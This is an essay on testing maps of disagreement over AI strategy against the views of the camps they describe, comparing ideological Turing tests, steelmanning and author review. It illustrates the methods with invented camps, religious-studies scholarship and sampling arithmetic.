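# Testing maps of AI strategy disagreement by asking each camp whether it is described correctly

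## What a crux map says and three ways to check it with the people it describes

A crux map is a text, table or diagram that lists the beliefs dividing two or more groups of people and each group's position on each belief. People draw crux maps of the debate over AI strategy, or what companies and governments should do as AI systems grow more capable. The maps are for readers who want to know why well-informed people arrive at opposite plans. These readers have often met neither side and have little else to go on, so it matters whether each group would say the map describes it correctly, and one way to find out is to ask its members.

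A person's belief is a crux if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion or preferred plan. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a handbook chapter for a course in reasoning, gives the example of someone who wants schools to have dress codes because they believe dress codes reduce distraction and soften social class differences. If this person sees good evidence that dress codes do neither, they may stop supporting them, or discover that they had another reason all along.

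A camp is a group of people whom a map treats as sharing a position, whether or not they see themselves as a group. A holder is a person who holds the position in question. The mapmaker is the person, team or language model that writes the map.

### An example map

Suppose a mapmaker divides the field into two camps, both invented for this example. The frontier camp wants to build advanced AI carefully, at the leading edge of the technology. The halt camp wants everyone to stop building advanced AI. The map has three entries.

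Timelines are estimates of when AI will match people at most intellectual work. The difficulty of alignment is how hard it is to make such a system pursue the aims its makers intend. The feasibility of international cooperation is the chance that governments could agree to stop development and verify that the others had stopped.

| Entry | Frontier camp | Halt camp |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Human-level AI is probably ten to twenty years away | Human-level AI will probably arrive within ten years, which is why building must stop |
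| Difficulty of alignment | Alignment is easy | Nobody will ever solve alignment |
| International cooperation | Governments cannot agree to a halt | Governments can agree to a halt if voters demand one |

It looks reasonable. Suppose, though, that four of the six cells are wrong, each in its own way.

### Four kinds of misstatement

A misstatement is an entry that gets a camp's belief, its strength, its role as a crux or its holders wrong.

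The alignment cell for the frontier camp misstates what its members believe. They think alignment is hard, but they build because they expect that someone less careful would otherwise build the same system. The mapmaker inferred their belief from their plan, assuming that people who go ahead must think it is safe. A reader who trusts the cell will offer them evidence that alignment is hard, which they already accept, and will be puzzled when they don't change course.

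The same camp's cell on international cooperation overstates its view. Its members think a halt is unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten, but the mapmaker has written "cannot". A person who sees one chance in ten might still support talks between governments, which would be a waste of time if there were no chance. Even if every member accepts a phrase, the mapmaker may still not know how strongly any of them believes it. Sabien retells a story from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* about CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When asked what numbers they meant, they gave answers from 20% to 80%.

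The halt camp's cell on timelines wrongly presents a belief its members hold as a crux. They expect human-level AI within ten years, but they would still want a halt if it were thirty years off. Public argument is a poor way to detect this kind of error, because people who argue to win have a motive to hide what their case rests on. Sabien describes a debater who buries the true crux among eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes effort on the others.

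A crux map also needs to distinguish beliefs that would change a person's estimate of the risk from beliefs that would change the plan they favor. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, an online request for readers to write down their own cruxes, uses the first sense. It counts a claim as a crux if a person gives it at least a 5% chance of being true and at least a 5% chance of being false, and if the answer would shift their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by at least 5%. Suppose a member of the halt camp gives a 70% chance to human-level AI within ten years, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it comes that soon and 40% if it comes later. By this definition, timelines are a crux for her estimate, but they aren't a crux for her plan if a 40% risk is already more than enough to make her want a halt. A map that presented her cruxes about risk as cruxes about plans would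 misstate her position even if every number were correct.

The same post allows for beliefs that matter only in combination, which a table with one belief per row can't show. One respondent, for example, said his median date for strong AI could be more than ten years later if two of his claims both proved false.

The last faulty cell, the halt camp's on alignment, contains a belief that most of the camp does not hold. One prominent member has written that nobody will ever solve alignment, and the mapmaker attributed that view to the whole camp. Most of the others think a few decades of research might solve it, and they want the halt to allow time for that research. A mapmaker can make the same mistake about membership, for instance by putting everyone employed at an AI company in the frontier camp, including staff who would welcome a treaty.

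A mapmaker can check for these errors with an ideological Turing test, steelmanning or author review. The three methods differ mainly in who judges.

### The ideological Turing test

In an ideological Turing test, a person states a view they reject, and people who hold that view judge the statement without knowing who wrote it. The name comes from Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge talks with a human and a computer and tries to tell them apart.

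The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the political version in June 2011 on the site Econlib; the text also appears as Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*. He was answering an interview in which another economist, Paul Krugman, had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan liked the standard and doubted the result. His remedy was a pair of chat rooms:

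- In one room Caplan would sit with five randomly chosen liberals who held doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal.
- In the other room Krugman would sit with five libertarians of the same kind, and libertarian readers would question them and vote.

Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He set no score that either had to reach, but the design suggests one. Voters who could not tell who the impostor was would pick him about one time in six, so a vote share near a sixth would mean that he had blended in. Caplan added that a fair contest compares intellectuals with other intellectuals, and people with others who work in the same field.

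His post also accidentally contains an example of the wrong-strength error. A reader named Ben pointed out in the comments that the quotation from Krugman left out its opening words, "In my experience with these things". Without them, a remark about some conservatives Krugman had come across became a claim about conservatives in general. Ben called the misrepresentation subtle, which seems fair. Mapmakers make the same kind of change when they shorten a paragraph to fit into a cell.

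The first attempts followed within days, and they show why the judges must not know who the writer is. Econlib (2011) linked to a piece in which the economist Brad DeLong wrote as a follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, and to one in which Caplan wrote as a conservative. Both men had signed their work, and one reader objected that these were not Turing tests because everyone knew roughly what the writers believed and would judge accordingly. Another compared DeLong's fourteen steps with Nozick's own position and reported that Nozick does not make the claims in eight of them or in part of a ninth. A third doubted that DeLong was trying to pass and thought the piece was mockery. Only the second complaint is about whether the description was accurate.

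Caplan wanted to measure a person's understanding, but a crux map is a piece of writing, so the procedure has to change. A mapmaker could ask several members of the frontier camp to write their own entry on alignment, shuffle the map's entry in among theirs, and ask other members to pick out the outsider's. Or the judges could mark each unsigned entry as a fair or unfair description of what they themselves think. The share who accept an entry is its endorsement rate, and the rate for entries written by real members gives a baseline, since members of one camp will not all accept each other's wording either. The judges cannot question a written entry, though, whereas Caplan's voters had an hour for questions and could have asked an impostor what would change his mind.

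Whether fooling or satisfying the holders proves that a description is true is a separate matter, and a disputed one.

### Steelmanning

Steelmanning means stating the strongest version of an opposing view that one can build, whether or not its holders believe that version. The name plays on the straw man, a weak version that is easy to refute. *Ideological Turing Tests*, a short reference entry by Multicore on the forum LessWrong, notes that steelmanning and the ideological Turing test have a similar motivation but work differently. The people who hold a view judge whether a description of it passes an ideological Turing test, whereas the writer, or perhaps a reader who finds the argument impressive, can judge a steelman without consulting anyone from the camp.

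This makes steelmanning easy, and it guards against caricature. A mapmaker who steelmans the frontier camp will replace "alignment is easy" with something stronger. She might write that AI systems will soon do most alignment research themselves, so the problem will shrink as the systems improve. That may well be a better argument, but the members of this camp gave a different reason, which was that someone less careful would go first. Writers disagree about whether improving the other side's argument does that side a favour, but when steelmanning is used to check a description, it can replace one wrongly attributed belief with another.

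### Author review and the rule behind it

In author review, the mapmaker openly shows a description to the people it describes and asks them to correct it, before or after publication. The mapmaker still controls the text, unlike in adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree design an inquiry and write it up together.

The idea behind it is older than Caplan's test and goes back to a rule for quarrels by the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991, reprinted from the *Harvard Business Review* of 1952) states the rule that before anyone speaks for themselves, they must restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction". An earlier wording, quoted by The Marginalian (2025), has the same two conditions. Rogers warned that this is far harder than it sounds.

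Rogers then imagined it on a larger scale. A neutral group would visit each of two countries in a dispute and summarise that country's views, revising the summary until the country agreed that it was right. The group would then circulate both summaries widely. This is essentially author review of a two-camp map. Rogers presented it as a thought experiment and said that nobody knew how to achieve such understanding between large groups that were far apart.

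Most people now know the rule as the first of "Rapoport's rules," which the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who worked on conflict, had taken it up in a 1960 book and in the 1961 paper *Three Modes of Conflict*, where he credited it to Rogers. In the version The Marginalian (2014) quotes, the critic should restate the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement, followed by anything learned from the target, before criticizing.

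Dennett's wording is the one usually quoted. The wiki article *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces his note explaining that he wrote the rules from memory of an old correspondence with Rapoport, by then apparently lost. In his 1961 paper, Rapoport asks each opponent "to state the case of the other to the other's satisfaction", which is close to Rogers. Dennett asks for a version that the target prefers to their own. That is closer to steelmanning, since people can be grateful for a better argument than the one they had, but it isn't quite the same because the target is still the judge. For checking a map, Rogers's demand for accuracy is safer than Dennett's standard.

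Dennett also used what was in effect author review. He sent the philosopher Robert Kane a draft chapter that disputed Kane's view of free will, and Kane replied that the treatment was "generally fair, far more so than one usually gets from critics". Dennett admits that other recipients were less cordial.

Even people who recommend the rule find it hard to follow. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a reply printed alongside that paper, criticizes a "wide discrepancy" between Rapoport's precepts and his own comments in the same issue. In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) observes that scientific and philosophical debaters almost never follow the rule, and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort. He still values it because he often has to form a quick impression of a debate, as do most people who open a crux map.

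The table shows how a mapmaker would apply the three checks to written entries. The last column is a judgement about where each check is weakest.

| Check | Who judges | Does the judge know the writer? | What counts as a pass | Error it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological Turing test | Holders of the view | No | Holders pick out the mapmaker's entry no more often than chance | A real belief wrongly presented as a crux |
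| Steelmanning | The mapmaker or a reader | Usually | The judge can think of no stronger version | A wrong belief, if it makes a good argument |
| Author review | The people described who agree to read it | Yes | The reviewers ask for no further corrections | A belief assigned to members whom nobody asked |

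## What a holder's approval can and cannot prove

The ideological Turing test and author review both let the people described judge whether the description is correct. Scholars of religion have long disagreed about whether such people deserve that authority. Their work resembles mapping AI strategy disagreement, since they also describe what other people believe, often for readers who have never met a believer.

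### The case for letting holders judge

In *Comparative Religion*, an essay from the late 1950s, Wilfred Cantwell Smith argued that a scholar's claim about a religion is valid only if the people who hold that faith can accept it. A scholar can study temples, scriptures and rites without consulting anyone, he reasoned, but has to infer what they mean to the people who use them. Believers are better placed to judge whether that inference is right. Smith described their response as a kind of experimental control, which can help correct a mistaken account.

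Most cells in a crux map make claims about what a camp's members believe. When a mapmaker writes that the frontier camp thinks alignment is easy, the claim is true only if the camp's members think so. If nearly all of them sincerely deny it, the cell is wrong, even if it would neatly explain why they keep building.

Smith limited believers' authority. He thought an outsider could discover external facts that insiders don't know or won't accept, and that a non-Christian might write an authoritative history of the church. Likewise, a mapmaker doesn't need the halt camp's permission to report who signed an open letter or who pays for a campaign. Smith also considered approval necessary but not sufficient, because a writer can "flatter or beguile" believers into accepting something false. He held that a believer speaks with authority only about the present, and added in a footnote that a believer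 has final authority only for himself.

Smith also did not think that insiders always describe themselves best. He reported that some Muslims had privately conceded that part of a book by Kenneth Cragg, a Christian cleric, explained Islam to Christians better than any modern Muslim had. He wanted statements that made sense within at least two traditions at once. If Muslims met Buddhists, they would need a description of Islam that the Muslims recognized and the Buddhists understood. Entries in a crux map likewise need to be recognized by the camp they describe and understood by another camp. An entry full of the halt camp's private vocabulary might satisfy all its members but confuse a reader from the frontier camp.

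### The case against

Bruce Lincoln, a historian of religions at the University of Chicago, argues nearly the opposite in *Theses on Method* (1996). He holds that a scholar who lets the people under study "define the terms in which they will be understood" has stopped working as a scholar. Such a writer may be a respectable friend or advocate, or a less respectable cheerleader. Lincoln wants scholars to ask who is speaking, to what audience, with what interests, and who wins and loses if the speaker persuades people. Believers may not enjoy these questions, but he writes that good conscience should prevail when it conflicts with good manners.

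*Religion Scholar Versus Advocate* (McCutcheon and Kessler, 2013), an interview, raises a different worry. Michael Kessler asked whether scholars should help clear up misconceptions about religious communities. Russell McCutcheon, who thinks scholars of religion should be critics rather than caretakers, objected to the word "misconceptions" and asked who decides what counts as one. He had taught many evangelical students who told him in all seriousness that Roman Catholics are not Christians. If he corrected them, he would be taking one orthodoxy's side against another. He would rather study how people draw such boundaries and what they have at stake in them. For McCutcheon, then, an insider's account is part of what a scholar has to explain, and the scholar is not bound by it.

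A mapmaker can let holders judge how she describes their beliefs if she keeps those descriptions separate from explanations of why they hold them. "Members of the frontier camp expect that someone less careful would build the same system" reports a belief, and the members are the right people to ask whether it is accurate. "They find this argument convincing because their salaries depend on it" is an explanation. Members would probably deny it whether it was true or false, so their denial is weak evidence either way.

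Lincoln's objection still applies to vocabulary. Suppose the frontier camp insists that the map call its plan "responsible development". The halt camp thinks the plan is irresponsible, so adopting the label would concede the point in dispute. Holders should be able to reject a belief the mapmaker has wrongly attributed to them, but that doesn't mean they should choose the words for everything else.

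McCutcheon's point is harder to accommodate. Somebody drew the line between the frontier camp and the halt camp, and a mapmaker who asks "the members" whether an entry is right has already accepted that line. Their approval cannot show that the line is in the right place, however many of them approve.

### False passes

Holders can accept a bad entry, most easily when it is vague. Members of both invented camps would agree that "alignment is a serious challenge", so everyone would approve a map with that sentence in both cells, but it wouldn't show why they disagree. Mapmakers can catch such entries by also asking members of the opposing camp whether each entry describes their own view. If both camps accept an entry equally often, it doesn't mark a division between them. Asking for numbers also helps, because people can agree on a phrase while meaning different probabilities by it, as the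 CIA analysts discovered when they compared what they had meant by "serious possibility".

An entry can also pass because it sounds right. Multicore treats passing an ideological Turing test as a sign of deep understanding, but critics of the test have objected that a political ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, which an impostor could memorize. Someone could pass as a follower of Austrian economics by paraphrasing a few pages from a libertarian institute's website without knowing what they mean.

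Critics have also cited the physicist Alan Sokal, who published a deliberately nonsensical article in a cultural studies journal. His case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the editors knew he was a physicist and later said this was part of what interested them. An ideological Turing test would have hidden his profession from them.

The general objection also has good replies. Caplan's voters were to ask questions for an hour, and good questions require answers that no website contains, much as a mathematics teacher alters a familiar problem to find out who has only memorized the solution. One can also doubt that a person who answers every such question correctly lacks anything worth calling understanding.

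The objection matters less for a map when the mapmaker only copies, because a sentence copied faithfully from the camp's own website may be correct, which is what the reader needs, even if the mapmaker doesn't understand it. But mapmakers usually shorten, combine and compare, and then the objection matters more, because someone who doesn't understand a sentence can't tell which of its words are safe to cut. The judges may then approve a damaged entry because it uses the camp's favorite phrases. They could test for understanding by asking the mapmaker a new question, such as what the frontier camp would say if its most reckless competitor went bankrupt. An answer that members recognize as their own view is better evidence of understanding than a well-chosen phrase.

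The most troubling false passes involve holders who sincerely accept a wrong account of their own view. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that people can fall for a straw man of their own position. Several theorists of argument have assumed that this hardly ever happens. They say a straw man normally fools an audience rather than the person whose argument it distorts, because she knows what she meant. Stevens describes two conditions that make people vulnerable.

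One is the lack of a concept. Stevens discusses Carmita Wood, who quit her job after a senior man repeatedly groped her, before the term "sexual harassment" existed. On a benefits form, she could only write that she had quit for personal reasons, and the office denied her claim. Stevens then imagines Susan, a woman in the same position, trying to explain to her father why she quit. He replies that every job has annoying people. Susan has no better description, so she accepts his, agrees that it was a poor reason to quit, and begs for her job back.

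The other condition is forgetting. People who have thought a question through tend to remember their conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. In another of Stevens's invented cases, a father named Finn argues carefully for sending his child to a private school. A year later, he can't remember the argument. When his partner James accuses him of rationalizing his snobbery, Finn concludes that he must have done so.

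A friendly listener only partly protects a speaker from accepting a wrong account of her reasons. In a second version of Susan's story, a sympathetic friend tries to make the best sense she can of what Susan says, and concludes that Susan disliked her colleagues and felt bad about turning down their romantic interest. Susan trusts her friend and accepts this account too. Stevens, drawing on the philosopher Trudy Govier, uses the term "toxic charity" for replacing a speaker's reasons with ones that fit the interpreter's own picture of the world. Author review is also a cooperative exchange, so a reviewer's goodwill toward a courteous mapmaker may lead them to approve an inaccurate description.

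The victim of an ordinary straw man can still compare the distorted version with what she meant. If she accepts the distortion, it can replace her own reasons, and then the person best placed to object no longer will. Stevens's argument shows that this is plausible but not that it is common. Susan and Finn are fictional, and Wood failed to state her reasons but did not adopt someone else's version of them. Stevens presumes that straw men of this kind are rarer than others.

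Mapmakers can guard against mistaken approval with little effort by asking holders to write down what they believe and why, in their own words, before showing them the map. A member of the frontier camp who settled the question years ago might read that she builds because AI systems will soon do most alignment research themselves, and agree. She is more likely to notice that this isn't her reason if she has just written that she builds because someone less careful would otherwise go first.

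### False fails

Holders can also reject a good entry. A week after he proposed the ideological Turing test, Caplan described on Econlib (2011) how someone could make him fail it. He didn't follow the news, so a question about an obscure scandal would expose him. He was bad at faking political moods such as ambivalence and angst. If asked for arguments, he might get carried away and defend things that real believers take for granted. He would also get current slang wrong, and he thought he might more easily imitate a liberal from the 1930s than a living one.

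A reader using the name rpl objected that the test was drifting from its purpose. Rpl argued that it was meant to check whether people could state their opponents' beliefs without caricature, and had never required them to share their opponents' interests and feelings.

Judges may spot the mapmaker's written entry because it is stiffer than the rest, and a wrong tone will count against it as heavily as a wrong belief. One editor could rewrite all the entries in the same plain style before the judges see them, as long as the members who wrote the originals confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. Or the mapmaker could stop asking judges to guess who wrote each entry, and ask only whether the entry fairly describes what they think.

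People sometimes dislike a description's content even though it's true. Smith mentions a 1951 *Time* article on the Muslim world that caused such offense that more than one Muslim country temporarily banned the magazine. The bans are good evidence of anger, but they don't identify a false sentence. A mapmaker who gets an angry reply should ask the reviewer to mark what is false separately from what is unfair or badly put, and to supply a replacement for each false sentence. If the reviewer can't say what the camp believes instead, the mapmaker has little reason to change the entry's content, though perhaps some reason to change its tone.

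Holders may reject an old entry because their views have changed. Suppose the halt camp's entry on timelines came from essays its members wrote three years ago, and most of them have since revised their dates. Their rejection would show that the map is out of date, but not that the mapmaker misread the essays. Every entry should therefore give the date of its evidence, and the mapmaker should ask reviewers whether the entry was ever right.

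The remaining false fails come from disagreement among the holders. If half the halt camp rejects "a few decades of research might solve alignment", the sentence may still describe the other half accurately. If the objectors are scattered through the camp and complain about different words, the wording is probably bad, but if they all belong to one organization and want the same correction, the mapmaker has probably treated two camps as one.

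### Who may speak for a camp

A camp's best-known author is the final authority on what he himself thinks, but his fame doesn't make him typical of the camp. If he would like the whole camp to agree with him, he is also not a neutral witness to whether it does. Mapmakers may be tempted to ask him because he has written the most and is the easiest to find, and one entry in the example map is already wrong because it treated a famous author as typical. Lincoln describes this error in the study of religion, where scholars let texts by Brahmins, the priestly caste, define Hinduism, or take the statements of male elders for the religion of the Nuer people. Lincoln argues that these scholars repeat the misrepresentations of the informants they have favored.

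A random sample of members gives a better picture of the camp, but someone must first decide who belongs to it. Organizers of an ideological Turing test have the same problem when they recruit genuine believers, because someone must certify that they are genuine. McCutcheon's students illustrate the risk, since a survey of Christians run by people who don't count Catholics as Christians would show wide agreement on subjects that divide Christians.

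For a map of AI strategy, it would be safer to sort people by the plan they favor than by their employer or the label they use. Asking "Do you want everyone to stop building advanced AI?" will put some staff of AI companies in the halt camp, where they belong on that question. Judges should then say only whether an entry describes their own view. Surveys have found that people can be wrong about what their own side thinks, so a member's guess about the other members is much weaker evidence than a report of her own view.

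Critics within the camp are also worth asking because they are less likely to be flattered and may know which assumptions their colleagues never state. A loyal member might accept "we would support a verified treaty" because it sounds reasonable, while a critic who has attended the meetings could report that nobody ever seriously considers one. But critics have their own quarrels and may describe their colleagues as inaccurately as any outsider would. The mapmaker can use their objections to choose which entries to check with the sample.

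If the map names a person, that person should review the entry. Only a sample of the camp can support a claim about what "most of the halt camp thinks", and the map should give the share of that sample who agreed.

### Accepting a belief is not accepting it as a crux

Even a well-chosen sample can approve an entry that contains a serious error. The example map's entry on the halt camp's timelines reads, "Human-level AI will probably arrive within ten years, which is why building must stop." In this invented camp, the plan doesn't depend on the belief. Members who recognize both as their own can easily overlook the words "which is why." Their approval is good evidence that they hold the belief and favor the plan, but poor evidence that the belief is their reason for the plan.

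The mapmaker therefore also has to ask, "If you changed your mind about this, would your plan change?" For this entry she might ask, "Suppose you became convinced that human-level AI was thirty years away. Would you still want everyone to stop building now?" She gives a figure because someone asked a vaguer question might imagine moving only from ten years to eleven, which would change hardly anyone's plan, and she could miss a crux that a larger shift would reveal. She asks about the plan because a belief can greatly change someone's estimate of the risk without changing what they want done about it.

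Truthful answers can mislead a mapmaker who asks about one belief at a time. Suppose a member wants a halt because she expects human-level AI soon and because she thinks any company able to build it would become too powerful. If either reason would be enough for her, she will truthfully say that giving up the first would not change her plan, and say the same about the second. The mapmaker would then conclude that she has no cruxes. Only a question about giving up both would show that her plan depends on holding at least one of them.

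People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. The supporter of dress codes in Sabien's example might sincerely say that distraction is the whole reason, then discover another reason only after seeing the evidence. Holders have less authority on this than on what they believe, because they have to predict what they would do in a situation they have not been in.

Former members can help show whether a belief is a crux, since some of them have changed their minds about it. If it was a real crux, they may have left the camp as a result, so a sample of current members would miss them. If several people wanted a halt, came to expect human-level AI much later, and then stopped wanting a halt, timelines were probably a crux for them. If others pushed their forecasts back just as far and still want a halt, timelines were probably not a crux for them. Both groups can report what happened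 when their beliefs changed, but their reports don't settle whether timelines are a crux for everyone else.

### How many holders to ask

In a hypothetical example, the mapmaker cuts the timelines entry down to the belief it contains, "Human-level AI will probably arrive within ten years". Members of the halt camp accept 80% of the statements about timelines that fellow members write. The mapmaker shows her own statement to five members, and three accept it. Her endorsement rate of 60% is below the members' 80%, but a statement as good as their own would sometimes score that low by chance.

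To find out how often, assume that each judge accepts a good statement with probability 0.8. The chance that exactly *i* of *n* judges accept it is

C(*n*, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* judges from *n*. To get the chance of three acceptances or fewer from five judges, add up the chances for zero, one, two and three.

| Judges who accept, out of five | Ways it can happen | Chance of each way | Total chance |
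|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2^5 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.2^4 | 0.0064 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.8^2 × 0.2^3 | 0.0512 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 | 0.2048 |
| 3 or fewer | | | 0.2627 |

So a good statement would get three acceptances or fewer about 26% of the time, and the mapmaker has learned very little. If she asks twenty members and twelve accept, her endorsement rate is still 60%. But the same sum from zero to twelve, with *n* = 20, is 0.032, so a good statement would do that badly only about 3% of the time. That gives her reason to suspect the wording or the belief, though the 3% is not the probability that her statement is good.

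Small samples also let bad entries through. If only 60% of a camp would accept a statement, five judges will still give it four or five acceptances about 34% of the time. Twenty judges will give it thirteen or more about 42% of the time, so even twenty can't reliably catch such an entry. On a long map, some good entries will also look bad by chance. If twenty judges assess each of twenty good entries, and the results for different entries are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one entry will get twelve acceptances or fewer.

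The calculations assume that the judges are independent, so that each has an 80% chance of accepting a good statement regardless of how the others vote. That assumption fails if colleagues discuss the entry before voting, or if members all learned their views from the same essay. As an extreme case, suppose the twenty judges come from four offices of five people each, and everyone in an office votes the same way. The mapmaker then has only four independent verdicts. A good statement would get twelve or fewer acceptances whenever at least two offices rejected it, and the chance of that is about 18%, compared with 3% for twenty independent judges. She should recruit judges from different places and collect their answers before they can compare them.

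The 80% rate at which members accept each other's statements is also an estimate. If the true rate is 70%, a statement of the same quality would get twelve or fewer acceptances out of twenty about 23% of the time, so that result would be no cause for concern. The mapmaker therefore needs many verdicts on the members' own statements as well as on hers.

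## Steelmanning: the strongest version against the held version

Recruiting twenty judges for every entry is a lot of work. Steelmanning is appealing largely because it needs no judges, but without them there is nobody to object when the text drifts away from what the camp believes.

### Building a steelman step by step

The halt camp's entry on international cooperation, "Governments can agree to a halt if voters demand one," is one of the two that the mapmaker got right. Suppose she now tries to improve it.

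She first looks for the entry's conclusion, which seems to be that governments can agree to a halt. She keeps that part and drops "if voters demand one" as a detail. But the members believe the condition too. They think governments will do nothing unless voters push them, so they run public campaigns and don't brief diplomats. Without the condition, a reader can't understand why the camp spends its time this way.

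Next she replaces the premises she finds weak. The idea that voters could force a treaty seems naive to her, so she changes the entry to read, "Governments can agree to a halt because each fears what its rivals might build." This changes the crux. If a poll showed that voters would never care about AI, members of the halt camp might give up on a treaty, but the poll would not weaken the new argument.

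Finally, she adds better evidence by writing that only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could check whether everyone had stopped. If most members have never thought about chips, and a few would oppose the inspections, the entry now credits the camp with an argument that most of its members don't make. The evidence also makes the camp sound more confident than it is. If members put the chance of a treaty at 30% even with voters behind it, a reader of the improved entry will probably guess a higher figure.

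The result describes the camp less accurately than the entry she started with, though it may well make a better case for a treaty than the camp's own. Showing it to members may not reveal the problem, for the reasons Stevens gives.

### Bensinger's case for describing people first

Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), a LessWrong post, collects several years of objections to steelmanning. ITT stands for ideological Turing test. Bensinger mainly argues that what a person believes is a factual question, but people who steelman tend to treat it as a game in which fairness requires them to credit each side with a plausible view. Replacing a mistaken belief with a more plausible one hides the mistake and makes the person's behavior harder to explain.

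He also quotes two people whose views on AI others often describe. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about advanced AI, wrote that steelmanning usually "ends up as weakmanning by comparison", meaning that the supposed improvement is worse than the original argument. Both were reporting their own experience and gave no count, so their remarks don't show how often this happens.

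Someone who tries to strengthen an argument can end up with a weaker version than the one its holder has in mind. A commenter in the discussion of *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a later reply to Bensinger, explained how. Suppose a woman bases position P on five arguments, A1 to A5. She leaves out A1 because it seems too obvious to mention, and A4 and A5 because they are too subtle for a short text. A2 and A3 lose something when she puts them into words, and more when a reader interprets them. The reader then strengthens A2 and A3 as he understood them, but they may still be weaker than the ones she had in mind, and the other three are missing. He won't notice, because he has improved the version he received.

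Bensinger would rather people tried to pass each other's ideological Turing tests. He cares only whether they can describe the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, not whether they get the jargon or manner of speaking right. This avoids most of the trouble with slang and moods that made Caplan expect to fail his own test.

He still finds steelmanning useful for brainstorming. Yudkowsky adds that it can help someone who has met an idea only in a poor popular version, such as quantum mechanics as told by the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra, and doesn't want to dismiss the real thing because of it. He also accepts steelmen that people openly offer as their own. A critic might say that she rejects someone's reason for X but grants X for a different reason, as long as she is ready to hear that the original reason matters later. The original reason would matter for the halt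 camp, because its premise about voters is also its reason for campaigning.

### Davis's case for repairing the argument

Zack Davis took the opposite view to Bensinger in his January 2024 reply, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. He argues that an ideological Turing test measures how well someone can model another person's view of the world, whereas he usually wants to know about the world itself. He admits that he couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and he considers this a real gap in his understanding, but he accepts it because his time is limited. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on his views before criticizing them, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

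Davis thinks people who want the truth routinely repair flawed arguments. If a critic raises a flawed objection, and a corrected version would expose a serious weakness in Davis's position, he can win the exchange by rebutting only the original, but he learns nothing. He compares repairing arguments to programming, where people so often accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes that the habit has no special name.

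Steelmanning can also help people understand each other, which Bensinger gives it little credit for. A commenter on Bensinger's post described arguing about free will with a religious person for more than an hour. At the end, the religious person revealed that they had accepted the substance of his point all along and objected only to his wording, which they found misleading. Their own version was that humans have free will and God has perfect knowledge of the future. The commenter thought that if the religious person had steelmanned him sooner, they could both have spent the hour on their real disagreements.

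Davis concedes, however, that some people who believe they are steelmanning produce worse arguments than the originals, and he calls asking them to attempt an ideological Turing test "a crucial remedy". A commenter asked how anyone could steelman an idea they didn't understand. Davis agreed that a person who would do very badly on the test should just say "I don't get it". But he added that understanding is often partial, and that someone can follow a comment well enough to get something useful out of it even if they couldn't have written it.

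Bensinger mainly wants to understand people, while Davis mainly wants to find out what is true. As another commenter on Davis's post put it, steelmanning is best for positions rather than people. Neither writer counts how often each aim comes up, so their labels "normal" and "niche" are impressions.

An entry in the halt camp's column is a claim about what the camp's members believe, so Bensinger's argument applies to it. If they don't hold the improved argument, the entry is wrong. A reader deciding whether to support a halt needs the best argument for one, whoever thought of it, so she is in Davis's position.

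### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Scott Aikin and John Casey, who study fallacies, distinguish several ways of misdescribing an opponent, including one that makes the opponent look better. The last column applies their terms to the invented map.

| Form | What the writer does | Aikin and Casey's example | On the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | Distorts a real position to make it easier to attack | Philo reports a proposal to amend a philosophy association's job interviews, and Sophia objects to abandoning the system | The frontier camp thinks a halt unlikely, but its entry says governments "cannot" agree to one |
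| Weak man | Refutes the weakest of several real arguments and treats the whole case as beaten | A critic of the local food movement refutes its claim about fuel savings, ignores its other reasons and calls it "loco" | The halt camp's entry repeats one member's claim that nobody will ever solve alignment |
| Hollow man | Invents a silly position and gives it to a vaguely described opponent | A newspaper columnist makes up a crude speech and attributes the attitude to "some left-wing men" | "Some in the frontier camp don't care whether humanity survives", with no name or source |
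| Iron man | Replaces a poor argument or position with a better one | A congressman denies that Ronald Reagan ever raised taxes, and a blogger defends him by arguing that taxes fell overall | The frontier camp's entry says AI systems will soon do most alignment research |

Aikin and Casey don't think these moves are always wrong. A professor who turns a student's vague complaint about the philosopher John Rawls into a respectable objection shows the student how to improve it. A music teacher can get a student to notice his intonation by telling him he sounds like a tortured cat. In their view, the straw, weak and hollow forms become fallacies when a writer uses them to end a discussion too early and make the opponent look incompetent. *OSSA Day 3*, a post on their blog The Non Sequitur, reports that James Freeman broadly accepted their thesis at a conference but thought the examples, including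 the music teacher, were poor. His objection to the music teacher example seems fair, since the student has made no argument to distort.

A mapmaker needs a stricter standard than theirs, because an entry that overstates what a camp believes misinforms the reader even if the mapmaker admires the camp and wants the discussion to continue.

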